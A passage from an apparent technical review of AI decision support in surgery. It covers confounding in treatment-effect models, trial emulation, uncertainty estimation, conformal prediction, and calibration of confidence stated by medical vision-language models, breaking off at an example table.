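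*Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects in Acute Ischemic Stroke with Causal Transformation Models* (Herzog, Dürr and colleagues, 2026) uses records from 1,803 stroke patients at five European centres, some of whom had thrombectomy, in which a doctor pulls a clot out of a brain artery through a catheter. The patients who had the procedure had much worse strokes than those who did not, with a median severity score of 14 against 5. Three months later, 52.6% of them had a good outcome, against 60.7% of the others, so the raw figures make thrombectomy look harmful. Leaving out everyone who scored below 6 reversed the result, to 47.6% with the procedure and 39.6% without. In MR CLEAN, a trial that allocated 500 patients at random, the figures were 32.6% and 19.1%.

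The bias can also favour the bigger operation. *Population-based validation of the RANO categories for extent of resection in glioblastoma* covers 470 patients with an aggressive brain tumour. Those who had the most extensive removals had a median tumour volume of 6 mL, compared with 30 mL for all the patients. A network trained on such records might recommend removing more tumour only because patients with small tumours live longer. *Does Molecularly Guided Therapy Change the Surgical Goals of Glioma Resection?* notes that the evidence that extensive removal improves survival comes mainly from retrospective studies.

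Matching similar patients helps, but it can't balance factors that weren't recorded. In *Surgical vs. trans-catheter aortic valve replacement*, patients who received a new heart valve through a catheter died at 9.0 times the rate of those who had open surgery. Among patients matched for age, the ratio was 3.6. Some of the remaining difference may come from frailty or other illness. *Demographics and outcomes of patients younger than 75 years*, a study of the same choice in Rotterdam, acknowledges that subjective judgements missing from its data may have been vital to the decisions. *Causal Forests Versus Inverse Probability of Treatment Weighting* cites surgical expertise and hospital policy as other influences on which treatment a patient gets.

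A related problem is selective labels, which arise because records show how an operation turned out only for the patients surgeons chose to operate on. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the record, but 20 are visibly frail. Surgery would kill 5% of the robust patients and 25% of the frail ones. If surgeons operate only on the robust patients, a model trained on the results will estimate a 5% risk for all 100, although their average risk is 9% and the frail patients' risk is 25%.

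Testing the model on more surgical records would not expose this error, because surgeons had already screened those patients in the same way. Ren and colleagues excluded patients who did not have major surgery, which is unavoidable when modelling operative risk. The better surgeons are at noticing what the record omits, the more misleading their records are about patients they would have turned down.

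### Randomised trials and their limits

Random allocation removes confounding by indication, because chance decides who gets the operation. It can also show that the benefit varies between patients. *Antibiotics versus appendectomy for uncomplicated acute appendicitis* pools data on 2,101 adults from six trials. Complications occurred in 5.4% of patients assigned to antibiotics and 8.3% of those assigned to surgery, although the estimate of the difference was imprecise. Among patients with an appendicolith, a hard deposit that blocks the appendix, the rates were 15.0% and 6.3%. Trial evidence would therefore support a system that recommended surgery for patients with an appendicolith, provided that new patients resembled the trial patients.

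Finer distinctions between patients are much harder to make. Chen and colleagues tested 17 methods of estimating a treatment's effect on each patient, two of them based on deep neural networks. They used data from two trials of aspirin after a stroke, with 19,435 and 21,106 patients. For each method, they paired treated and untreated patients who had the same predicted effect, then measured how often the method correctly ranked two pairs by their actual difference in outcome. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the smaller trial, one method scored 0.97 on the patients it had learned from but 0.49 on new patients, and none of the 17 scored above 0.53 on new patients. Yet even simple methods predicted the patients' outcomes well.

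Aspirin may be an unusually hard test because it spares only about 13 patients in 1,000 from death or dependency, so there may be little variation in benefit to find. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, several simple methods did recover individual effects when those effects varied and the model had the right form. Operations often have larger effects than aspirin, but surgical trials are usually far smaller. In *Modeling treatment effect heterogeneity in prophylactic lumbar drainage*, Babel, Peeran and Jonathan (2025) estimated individual effects from a trial of 287 patients with bleeding around the brain, some of whom had spinal fluid drained through the lower back. A web tool already lets clinicians enter a patient's details and get an estimated benefit. Before relying on it, they should ask for a test of its estimates on patients from another trial.

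### Making records imitate a trial

If no trial exists, researchers can emulate one. They write down the trial they would have liked to run, including who could enter, which treatments it would compare and when follow-up would start, and then apply those rules to existing records.

In studies of surgery, it is hard to choose the date from which to start following patients. *A Statistical Framework for Understanding Causal Effects* (2025), on weight-loss operations, notes that patients who never had surgery have no obvious "time zero". Counting everyone from diagnosis would favour surgery, because surgical patients had to survive long enough to have the operation. The study therefore runs a series of imaginary trials. At the start of each one, researchers check which patients are eligible and follow them all from that date.

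Emulation still depends on assumptions, three of which Tamo, Chouhan and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning for Surgical Interventions*, set out:

- The record contains every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.
- Every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. If surgeons never operate on people with severe heart failure, records can't show how those people would fare.
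- One patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which may fail if patients compete for intensive care beds.

Researchers can at least partly check the second assumption by looking for groups that always got the same treatment. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) states that no amount of data can confirm the first assumption. *Local Instrumental Variable Methods to Address Confounding and Heterogeneity* describes that first assumption as doubtful for emergency surgery, because health records tend to include too little detail about how severe a case was.

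One way around this problem is to use differences between hospitals. *How does a local instrumental variable method perform across settings* describes a study of emergency surgery at 174 English hospitals, some of which operated far more readily than others. Similar patients might therefore get different treatment depending on where the ambulance took them, somewhat as if they had been assigned to treatment at random. But the method assumes that a hospital's readiness to operate affects patients only through the decision to operate. If hospitals that operate more also have better surgeons or nursing, the comparison is not valid.

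### Models that estimate who benefits

Treatment-effect models estimate which patients would benefit most from a treatment. A common type, the causal forest, combines many decision trees that split patients into groups with different treatment effects. *The High-benefit Approach* gives a simplified example in which a treatment reduces harmful events by 3 percentage points in women over 65 but increases them by 2 points in men with lower blood pressure. These models can use data from trials or patient records, but using records requires the same assumptions as emulating a trial.

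In *An Interpretable AI Tool for SAVR vs TAVR*, Stoumpou, Tysarowski and colleagues (2025) built a model to choose between open surgery and a catheter procedure for replacing a narrowed aortic valve. The model is not a neural network, but the way they tested it is instructive. At Hartford Hospital in Connecticut, 5.3% of surgical patients and 12.7% of catheter patients died within five years. After the team matched 236 patients by surgical risk and other features, the rates were closer, at 6.8% and 8.5%. Matching left 17 of the 39 features less balanced than before.

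Next, the team trained a survival model for each procedure and used the models' predictions to build a decision tree. The tree sorts patients into five groups by heart anatomy, pumping function and a blood protein linked to frailty, and recommends one procedure for each group. Stoumpou and colleagues estimated that following it would lower five-year mortality by 20.2% at Hartford and by 13.8% at a second hospital, St. Vincent's. However, those estimates came from survival models trained on the same matched Hartford patients used to build the tree. If the models were wrong about who benefits, the estimates would be wrong in the same way.

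A second check used actual deaths and gave larger reductions, of 55% and 43%. But only 18 of the 236 matched patients died. In the largest group, for which the tree recommends surgery, five of the 49 catheter patients died. The calculation replaced their mortality with the 2.1% seen after surgery, which was based on one death among 47 patients.

The raw death rates at St. Vincent's are less encouraging. Of the 119 patients there who had received the procedure the tree would recommend, 18 died (15.1%), compared with 22 of the 186 who had received the other procedure (11.8%). Because the groups differed in other ways, this doesn't prove that the advice was harmful, but it does show that the reported improvement depends on the adjustment. St. Vincent's also had no CT measurements of the heart, so the team estimated them, including some that the tree needs.

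Trials could provide a better test. *Transcatheter versus surgical aortic valve replacement in low-risk patients* found that an apparent survival advantage for surgery at one year came largely from observational data, whereas analyses of trials alone favoured the catheter. Over longer periods, the two procedures look similar on average. Cardiac Interventions Today's *TAVR and SAVR in Low-Risk Patients Show Comparable Outcomes* (2025) reports no significant difference after seven years in a trial of 1,000 patients. Houston Methodist's *Six years in how new TAVR data should shape patient selection today* describes another trial, in which 20.9% of catheter patients and 18.7% of surgical patients had died after six years. Some patients could still do better with one procedure than the other. To test this, researchers could group the trial patients by the tree's recommendation and compare the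 two randomised arms within each group.

Tamo and colleagues used a neural network, in part to estimate how spinal fusion affects adolescents with a curved spine compared with no surgery. The network first predicts each patient's questionnaire scores under both options. It then estimates a provisional effect for each patient by subtracting the score without surgery from the score with surgery, using the actual score for the option the patient received and the predicted score for the other. A second network learns to predict these effects. Training gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone like them, to offset the surgeons' choices about whom to operate on.

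The check on the network's estimates is weak. For each patient, the team found the most similar people in the same records, both with and without surgery, and treated the difference between the two groups' scores as the true effect. If the records omit something that influenced the surgeons' decisions, this comparison and the network's estimate can share the same bias. For physical function, the average squared error was 0.196, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.44 between the two. That is nearly four times the average estimated benefit of 0.12, although some of the gap reflects ordinary variation between patients. The paper also describes all 368 patients as having had spinal fusion, so it is unclear who was in the group without surgery.

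Herzog and colleagues came closer to a proper test by training a model on stroke records and checking its predictions against the MR CLEAN trial. The model predicted that thrombectomy would raise the share of patients with good outcomes by 10.8 percentage points on average. In the trial, the increase was 13.5 points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 21.9). But the model's predictions were far too high both with and without the procedure. It predicted good outcomes in 38.3% of patients without thrombectomy and 49.1% with it, while the trial's figures were 19.1% and 32.6%. Because the benefit is the difference between the two rates, these errors mostly cancelled out.

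A model can also get the average right and still be wrong about individual patients. Herzog and colleagues built theirs so that thrombectomy helps everyone to some extent, so it could never identify a patient like B. They showed that treated patients with better predicted outcomes tended to recover better, but this only tests prognosis. Testing whether the model predicts benefit would require comparing treated and untreated trial patients at each level of predicted benefit.

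Some researchers instead compare patients who happened to receive a model's recommended treatment with those who did not, as in *Individualized Analysis of Nipple‐Sparing Mastectomy Versus Modified Radical Mastectomy Using Deep Learning*. This reintroduces confounding, because the two groups may have differed before treatment. *Magnetocardiography Combined With the SYNTAX Score for Exploratory Modeling* shows how misleading the comparison can be. Its model predicts which treatment clinicians would choose for severe coronary artery disease. Rates of heart attack, stroke and similar events differed between patients whose treatment matched the prediction and those whose treatment did not, but after adjustment the hazard ratio was 1.08 (interval 0.42 to 2.83). The paper rightly rejects a causal interpretation of the difference.

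*Individualized treatment recommendations for patients* estimates that following a deep network's advice on head and neck cancer would have extended survival by 4 to 10 months over five years. This estimate is based on past patients, so a hospital should not treat it as a trial result.

### Stopping at a prediction

A developer who can't support a comparison of outcomes with and without surgery can limit the system to perception or prediction. This assumes that the surgeon can judge the likely outcome without surgery from other evidence and won't mistake a risk for advice. An 8% risk of death shown beside patient A's name could look like a reason not to operate. The display should therefore label the figure "risk of death if operated on" and, where a relevant trial exists, show its results for similar patients.

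Some decisions need only a prediction. A hospital can use MySurgeryRisk to plan how many intensive care beds to keep free next week without estimating what would happen if the operations were cancelled. Ren and colleagues also propose using a high score to trigger extra preparation, such as a consultation with a geriatrician or help with nutrition. This is a mild recommendation, since the patients at highest risk may not be those who benefit most from a consultation. But an unnecessary consultation does far less harm than an unnecessary operation, so weaker evidence may be enough.

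Perception systems avoid much of the problem, because the accuracy of a blood vessel's outline does not depend on what the surgeon does next. But even an accurate outline of a tumour may not show how much tissue to remove. A system that also marks where the surgeon should stop cutting is making a recommendation, which needs evidence that patients do better when surgeons stop there.

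## Getting a confidence value from the network

A figure such as "carotid: 75%" can come from any of several calculations. One might reflect how blurred the artery's edge looks, and another how closely the image resembles the training videos. A developer needs to know which calculation produced the figure before anyone can check its accuracy.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

A network's output can be uncertain because the case is ambiguous, meaning the image or record fits more than one answer. If fat covers the cystic duct, the video doesn't show exactly where the duct runs, and training on more videos of covered ducts would not change that. The output can also be uncertain because the case is unfamiliar, meaning the training data contained little like it. A network trained on ordinary anatomy may wrongly outline a duct that takes an unusual course, even when the duct is in plain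 view. Training on more examples of such ducts would help.

Researchers call the first kind aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. *Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues, 2024) describes epistemic uncertainty as doubt about which mathematical function the network should have learned. Where training cases are plentiful, only a narrow range of functions fits them. Far from those cases, many functions fit equally well, and training settles on one more or less by accident.

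The distinction matters because a surgeon should respond differently to each. Clearing away fat, or checking for an artery with an ultrasound probe, can resolve an ambiguity. If the case is unfamiliar to the network, it may be safer to ignore its output. Surgical video produces both problems. *Meta-SurDiff* (2025), on recognising the current step of an operation, traces uncertainty to ambiguous frames and to steps that are rare in the training videos. Besides the changes of camera and technique mentioned earlier, *Frontiers of Innovation and Clinical Application in Endoscopic Endonasal Transsphenoidal Surgery* lists white balance, bleeding and a dirty lens as things that can make pituitary video unfamiliar.

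### The softmax and its temperature

The softmax probability is the confidence value that requires the least extra computation, because a classification network usually computes it anyway. If the network's scores (logits) for three classes are 4, 2 and 1, the softmax converts them into probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, so the confidence in the top answer is 84%.

The network's probability for a class can reflect ambiguity. If half of a set of near-identical training frames are labelled "vein" and half "pedicle", the network gets the lowest average penalty by giving each class 50%. But a large network can fit its training labels almost perfectly, which pushes its probabilities towards 100% and may make them too high on new cases.

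Temperature scaling is the usual correction. It divides every score by the same number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$p_i = e^{s_i/T} / \sum_j e^{s_j/T}$

With $T=1$ nothing changes. With $T=2$, the scores 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the top probability falls from 84% to 63%. A temperature below 1 would raise it. To choose $T$, a developer runs the finished network on cases kept out of training, tries a range of values and keeps the one with the lowest average penalty. The extra division takes almost no time during surgery. It also leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so the network gives the same answers.

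Temperature scaling is limited because it applies the same temperature $T$ to every case. If a network is overconfident about inflamed gallbladders and accurate about healthy ones, any single $T$ will be wrong for at least one group. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, found that temperature scaling barely changed the calibration of a network that outlines blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies stayed at 3.8 percentage points with one way of computing the probabilities and rose from 3.7 to 3.9 with another. But the network was already fairly well calibrated, so there was little to correct.

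Temperature scaling does not deal with unfamiliar cases either. Take a yes-or-no network with a single input $x$ and a score of $3x$, trained only on cases with $x$ between −1 and 1. At $x=1$ the probability is 95%. At $x=10$, far outside the training data, the score is 30 and the probability is within a trillionth of 100%. Setting $T=2$ still leaves it above 99.9999%. Lindenmeyer and colleagues note that real networks, though more complicated, also mostly behave like straight lines outside the range of their training data.

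### Scores and maps for outlined anatomy

A developer can use the network's probability for each pixel to produce the certainty maps and per-structure scores that neurosurgeons preferred. The survey that found this preference used invented values.

The same group has since computed real scores during operations. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that outlines the carotid arteries and the sella, the bony hollow that holds the pituitary gland. For each structure, the system averages the predicted probability over the pixels the network has labelled as that structure. It updates this average 24 times a second and smooths it so that the number doesn't flicker. The surgeon can press a pedal to see a label such as "Sella: 92%".

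This score takes very little computation, but the average leaves out any pixels the network missed. A network could therefore mark one clear fragment of an artery, miss the rest and still score 90%. In tests before the trial, the network found 88.0% of the sella's pixels but only 13.6% of the carotid's. If a pixel gets a label only when its probability exceeds 50%, the score also can't fall below 50%, however poor the outline. Khan and colleagues describe the score as the model's confidence in the displayed outline and do not treat it as a measure of accuracy.

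A probability map can be more useful if it covers the whole image. A pixel with a 40% probability of being carotid falls outside the outline, but a surgeon would probably want to know about it before drilling there. Colouring only the pixels inside the outline hides that information.

Neither display shows whether the scene is familiar to the model. Khan and colleagues explain in their survey that such scores show how ambiguous a scene is to the model, because the model's parameters are fixed while it runs. With fixed parameters, the model produces one set of probabilities for each frame. The calculation doesn't compare the frame with the training frames, or the probabilities with those from another network that fits the training data equally well.

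Smoothing steadies the output but may make its probabilities less accurate. In *Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry*, Athreya, Melehy and colleagues (2026) used video of surgeons pushing a camera-guided tube through the abdominal wall. Their program, which is not a neural network, divides the picture into 28 sectors and names the tissue in each. On 71 recordings, combining several kinds of smoothing and anatomical rules raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.6% and cut label changes from 66.2 to 19.5 per sector per minute. But the full version's probabilities were worse, as measured by the logarithmic penalty, than those from a simpler version with only one learned smoothing step. That full version also uses later frames to label earlier ones, which is impossible during a live operation.

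### Repeating the prediction

One way to detect an unfamiliar case is to compare the predictions of several equally good networks. For a deep ensemble, a developer trains perhaps five networks on the same data, each from a different random start, and the system averages their probabilities for each new case. The networks' predictions should be similar for kinds of cases that were common in the training data and should differ for kinds that were rare.

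The ensemble can then separate the two kinds of uncertainty using entropy, which measures how undecided a probability is. For a yes-or-no question it is

$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$

Entropy is 1 when $p$ is 50% and 0 when $p$ is 0% or 100%. The entropy of the average probability is the total uncertainty. The average of the networks' own entropies is the part due to ambiguity. Subtracting that average from the total leaves the part due to disagreement between the networks, called mutual information. Here are three imaginary cases with four networks.

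| Probabilities from the four networks | Average | Total uncertainty | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The first two cases would look identical on a display that showed only the average. In the first, every network gives an uncertain answer. In the second, each network gives a confident answer but the answers conflict, which suggests that the training data was not enough to determine the answer.

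Monte Carlo dropout gets similar information from one network. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step of training, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same image through the network many times, with different units switched off each time. They use the spread of the results in place of disagreement between networks. Maganti used 30 passes with a dropout rate of 30%.

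A third method, test-time augmentation, changes the image rather than the network. Maganti ran each retinal image through the network six times, once unchanged and five times flipped or rotated, then turned the outputs back and compared them. The outputs varied more at a wrong pixel than at a right one 88.1% of the time, compared with 72.2% for dropout, and the method was 3.1 times faster. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) classes this as a measure of ambiguity, whereas dropout and ensembles are meant to measure unfamiliarity. The result may not carry over to surgery, because a retina looks plausible upside down, while flipping an abdominal image puts the liver on the wrong side. Varying the brightness or crop would probably work better.

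All three methods multiply the computing time. Video at 25 frames a second allows 40 milliseconds to process each frame. In *ATLAS* (2026), the largest version of a surgical anatomy network takes 13.16 milliseconds per frame on an H100, a data-centre chip. Three passes run one after another would just fit, but five would take 66 milliseconds and 30 would take 395. The smallest version takes 3.79 milliseconds, so ten passes would fit. Additional chips can run the passes in parallel, but they increase the cost.

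Systems used during surgery can also tolerate little added delay. The system in the pituitary trial already took 50–100 milliseconds from camera to screen, and surgeons noticed the lag in one operation when it was close to 100 milliseconds. A system could update its uncertainty estimate less often, such as once a second, but the estimate would be out of date whenever the camera moved. *MEGAN* (2025), which studies endoscopy video of the bowel, favours evidential learning, in which a network outputs a prediction and its uncertainty in a single pass. It warns that such networks usually learn from one expert's labels and can be overconfident where experts disagree.

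Disagreement between networks is an unreliable sign that a case is unfamiliar, even with unlimited computing power. Lindenmeyer and colleagues built an ensemble of 33 networks to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital, using records of 21,139 patients in Boston. The ensemble discriminated well, with an AUC of 0.868, and was well calibrated. Discarding the half of the predictions with the most disagreement raised the AUC by 0.056. But disagreement tended to be high where the predicted probability was ambiguous, and the gain shrank to 0.014 when the team compared only predictions with similar probabilities. In the same comparison, the gain was 0.002 for a Bayesian network, in which some parameters have a range of values instead of a single one. Discarding the most ambiguous predictions instead raised the AUC by 0.075.

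Lindenmeyer and colleagues argue that networks trained on the same data tend to bridge a gap between groups of cases in the same simple way. In a small demonstration, they removed some clusters of points from the training data, and the network drew a nearly straight line across the space. Several networks that draw the same line will agree with each other, but they may all be wrong. The researchers worry most about patients whose measurements are ordinary but occur in a combination that the training data did not contain. A weakness of their test is that all the patients came from one hospital, so perhaps few were truly unfamiliar.

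Results were more favourable in *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025), where disagreement rose on unfamiliar images as accuracy fell. However, average disagreement on the same measure was 0.013 for an ensemble and 0.002 for ten dropout passes, so a threshold chosen for one method would not work for the other. Even when average disagreement rises, the system may still fail to flag the particular image it gets wrong.

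### Distance from the training data

A more direct approach is to measure how far a case lies from the training cases. Comparing raw pixels works badly, because a small movement of the camera changes nearly all of them. Developers instead use the list of numbers that one of the network's later layers produces, known as its features. If $z(x)$ is this list for image $x$, a simple measure is the distance to the nearest training image:

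$d(x) = \min_i \lVert z(x) - z(x_i) \rVert$

To interpret the distance, which is not a probability, the developer needs to compare it with the distances measured for ordinary cases kept out of training. If 99% of those cases have a distance of 3 or less, a distance of 5 is unusual and the system can issue a warning.

This takes only one pass of the network plus a search, and summarizing the training features can shorten the search. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) uses density and distance among the features to estimate both ambiguity and unfamiliarity without repeated passes. High unfamiliarity with low ambiguity indicates a clear image of something the training data covered poorly. Lindenmeyer and colleagues also recommend methods that account for distance by design, although they did not test any.

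However, the distance depends on the features the network learned for separating the labelled structures, and these may not capture what makes a new case different. An unusual artery can then be close to familiar ones. One neurosurgeon in the display survey raised a similar objection, writing that "what the model perceives to be similar is NOT necessarily actually similar". An image can also be far from the training data for a harmless reason, such as a new camera with warmer colours. A large distance is therefore a reason to check the output, but a poor measure of how likely the output is to be wrong.

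### A monitor beside the network

Surgical video offers other clues that the network's outline may be wrong. The outline may break into fragments, jump across the screen between frames or be drawn on a blurred picture. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026) built a separate program that estimates the risk of failure from 22 such measurements, including several of the network's confidence. The program needs no access to the network's inner workings and takes about half a millisecond per frame.

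The team tested the monitor on a network that outlines instruments in robotic surgery. They degraded 825 test frames in six ways, including blur, noise and brightness changes, at five levels of severity. An outline counted as a failure if the area it shared with the correct outline was less than 75% of the total area the two covered. When the monitor was tested on a type of damage absent from its training, its AUC for detecting failures was 0.814. Entropy alone scored 0.481, slightly worse than guessing, because the network often produced wrong outlines with high confidence.

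The monitor could have scored well just by detecting image damage, so the team also tested it on damaged frames only. Its AUC was 0.946, against 0.594 for entropy. Part of that score comes from separating severe damage from mild, since severe damage causes more failures. Comparing frames within each severity level is fairer, and there the monitor's AUC was between 0.81 and 0.86, against 0.37 to 0.51 for entropy.

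The case for the monitor has two weaknesses. The test frames came from only three operations, and on undamaged video the 95% interval for the monitor's AUC ran from 0.69 to 0.99. When the team applied the monitor to a different network, SAM2, the simpler entropy measure did better, at 0.988 against 0.930, because SAM2's bad outlines usually had high entropy. A developer should try entropy first and add a monitor only if the network makes confident mistakes.

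### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction lets the user choose an error rate, then works out how cautious the output has to be to meet it. It typically gives a set of answers rather than one answer with a percentage attached. If the chosen error rate is 10%, the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. Conformal prediction can be used with any of the methods above.

Suppose a developer has a network that classifies tissue, 99 calibration cases that were not used to train it, and a target error rate of 10%.

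1. For each calibration case, the developer computes a score that is high when the network did badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct answer.
2. The developer sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. The cut-off is the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up if necessary, where $n$ is the number of cases and $\alpha$ is the target error rate. Here that is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.
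4. For a new case, the system includes every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, every answer with a probability of at least 15% goes into the set. A frame with 84% for pedicle, 11% for vein and 4% for background gets the set "pedicle". A frame with 48%, 40% and 12% for the same three answers gets "pedicle or vein", which shows the surgeon that the network can't distinguish the two.

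The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct answer. The guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor network produces larger sets.

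The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With 99 cases, the true coverage of a given cut-off typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. More calibration cases would reduce this difference.

A more serious problem is that the guarantee applies to all cases together, not to each kind of patient. If four fifths of a hospital's cases are common and one fifth are rare, the guarantee can hold overall but fail for the rare cases.

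| Cases | Number | Correct answer in the set | Correct answer missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 800 | 760 (95%) | 40 |
| Rare | 200 | 140 (70%) | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 100 |

The system meets its overall target exactly, but its error rate on the rare cases is 30%, three times what the surgeon was promised. If the rare cases are the inflamed gallbladders in which injuries are most likely, a surgeon who relies on the overall figure will be dangerously overconfident in the system.

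Pham and colleagues found a more pronounced version of this in their monitor. They set one alarm threshold so that it would miss 10% of failures overall. It missed only 5.2% at the worst level of image damage but 50.5% at the mildest, where a surgeon would have least reason to suspect a problem. Setting a separate threshold for each level brought every miss rate close to 10%, but it also caused more false alarms. Across all levels, the share of correct outlines that triggered an alarm roughly doubled, from 17.6% to 34.2%. At the mildest level it went from 12.8% to 58.7%. The team knew how badly each frame was damaged because they had damaged it themselves, whereas a system in use would have to estimate this.

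Separate cut-offs also need enough cases in each group. With a 10% target, the formula needs at least nine cases to give a cut-off, and with exactly nine the cut-off is the largest score. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) shows how hard it is to collect enough cases. It concerns the critical view of safety, the view of the anatomy that a surgeon should obtain before cutting in gallbladder removal. Under the standard rule, the developer takes the calibration videos in which the view was inadequate, finds the cut-off as above and lets the system confirm a view only if its score is above the cut-off. This limits false confirmations to 10% of inadequate views on average. The paper's test set of 300 videos was designed to check whether the false confirmation rate is higher when experts disagree about the view. Only about 58 of the videos were expected to count for that check, which gave it a 68%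 chance of detecting the expected excess.

Conformal prediction has also been tried on the movement of surgical instruments.

In *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory*, Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025) predicted where an instrument would move next in pituitary surgery. For numerical predictions like this, the method gives a range instead of a set. With a target of 70%, the range of directions contained the true one 69.8% of the time, but it was 112° wide. The ranges for direction and distance were both correct only 43.8% of the time, because either could miss. Correcting for this raised joint coverage to 67.8% but widened the range of directions to 212°. A surgeon would learn very little from a forecast that covers more than half the circle, even if its stated coverage is roughly right.

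The team calibrated the method on six patients and tested it on four. Hundreds of frames from one operation are similar, so they provide far less information than hundreds of separate cases. When the team reshuffled the data 20 times, coverage for distance had a standard deviation of 12.9 percentage points. A hospital that wants a guarantee for its next patient should count its calibration data in patients rather than frames.

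The guarantee also depends on the labels. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) points out that conformal prediction can't correct a systematic bias in the people who labelled the calibration cases. If they always draw the edge of a tumour too close to its centre, the method will reproduce their mistake 90% of the time.

### Confidence that a language model puts into words

A language model can answer a question about a scan and rate its confidence at 9 out of 10. It generates that rating the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the rating need not match the chance that the answer is right. Developers can also use the probabilities the model assigns to its words, but these become less reliable after the model is trained to follow users' preferences, and many commercial systems don't reveal them.

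*Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, June 2026) tested the confidence that two small models, MedGemma (4 billion parameters) and Qwen2-VL (7 billion), stated when answering multiple-choice questions about medical images. Each model was asked for a short rationale, an answer and a confidence from 1 to 10. On the hardest set of questions, Qwen2-VL was right 19.8% of the time, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 79 percentage points, so its stated confidence must have averaged about 99%.

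The team then trained the models to state their confidence more accurately. They made four versions of each training question by pairing either the real image or a black one with either the original answer options or altered ones. The model answered each version ten times, and the share of correct answers became the target for its confidence. If it got seven out of ten right, it should state a confidence of about 70%. A model that scores just as well with a black image is not using the image. This design trained the models to lower their confidence when replacing the image with a black one made their answers worse.

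Training penalised the squared difference between the stated confidence and the target. This rewards confidence that matches accuracy. If a model is right 70% of the time, a constant stated confidence of 100% gives an average squared error of 0.30 against the actual results, while 70% gives 0.21. Other penalties discouraged extreme confidence values and kept the model's answers from changing too much.

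The table shows the results for MedGemma. The AUC here is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Questions | Accuracy, before and after | Gap between confidence and accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA, also used for training | 70.5%, 80.5% | 14.6 points, then 18.4 | 0.63, then 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5%, 46.3% | 44.5 points, then 9.7 | 0.53, then 0.64 |
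| MedXpertQA, the hardest | 23.8%, 23.4% | 65.6 points, then 18.4 | 0.49, then 0.51 |

On the hardest questions, training removed most of the model's overconfidence, but its confidence values afterward did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A surgeon would see lower values and still not know which answers to trust. On questions from the same source as the training data, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew slightly, but confidence became a very good indicator of which answers were correct.

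Senoglu and colleagues also tried two methods from 2025. SteerConf asks the same question several times, with instructions that push the model towards more or less caution, and combines the replies. ConfTuner trains the model with a similar squared penalty but without the altered images and options. Across the three sets, SteerConf reduced MedGemma's average gap from 42 points to 28, ConfTuner to 31, and the new method to 16. SteerConf needed five passes per question, and the two trained models needed one. None of the methods did much better than chance at picking out correct answers on the hardest set.

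Both models are far smaller than the leading ones, so these figures don't show how overconfident the largest models are. The multiple-choice format also made the task easier, because every answer was either right or wrong. A surgeon who asks what to do about an unexpected bleed may get advice that identifies the right vessel but is wrong about the clamp, and a single confidence score of 9 out of 10 would not show which part to doubt.

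## Testing whether the stated confidence is true

To check whether a network is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence, an evaluator collects cases with known answers and compares the stated probabilities with those answers. A hospital can do this with its own records, without access to the network's inner workings. The arithmetic is fairly easy, but choosing the right cases and finding enough of them is harder.

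### Setting the rules before seeing the results

The evaluator should first check that the reference standard, meaning the recorded outcome, matches the outcome the model predicts. Rodríguez-Lima, Garzón-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk*, tested three risk scores for heart surgery at a hospital in Bogotá. One of them, the American STS score, predicts deaths in hospital or within 30 days of surgery, but the hospital's registry recorded only deaths in hospital. The score's predictions were too low, and counting deaths after discharge within the 30 days could only have widened the gap. When a model outlines an artery, the evaluator also has to decide how closely the outline must match the surgeons' own to count as correct.

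The sample should include every eligible patient treated between two fixed dates, except those whose data the developers used for training or for choosing a temperature. Leaving out patients with incomplete records makes the test too easy, since the system will be used on such patients. Filling in missing values also affects the result. In Bogotá, 60.3% of patients had no measurement of the pressure in their lung arteries, and the team assumed it was normal, which can lower a predicted risk but never raise it.

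Ideally, surgeons should not see the predictions during the test. If a warning leads them to prevent a complication, an accurate prediction will look like a false alarm.

It also helps to fix the plan so that nobody can change it unnoticed. In *When accuracy hides risk*, the gallbladder video study described earlier, the researchers locked their protocol, code and thresholds with a digital fingerprint before they downloaded the test labels.

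### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose a network gives each of 1,000 patients one of three risks of a complication.

| Stated risk | Patients | Events expected | Events observed | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
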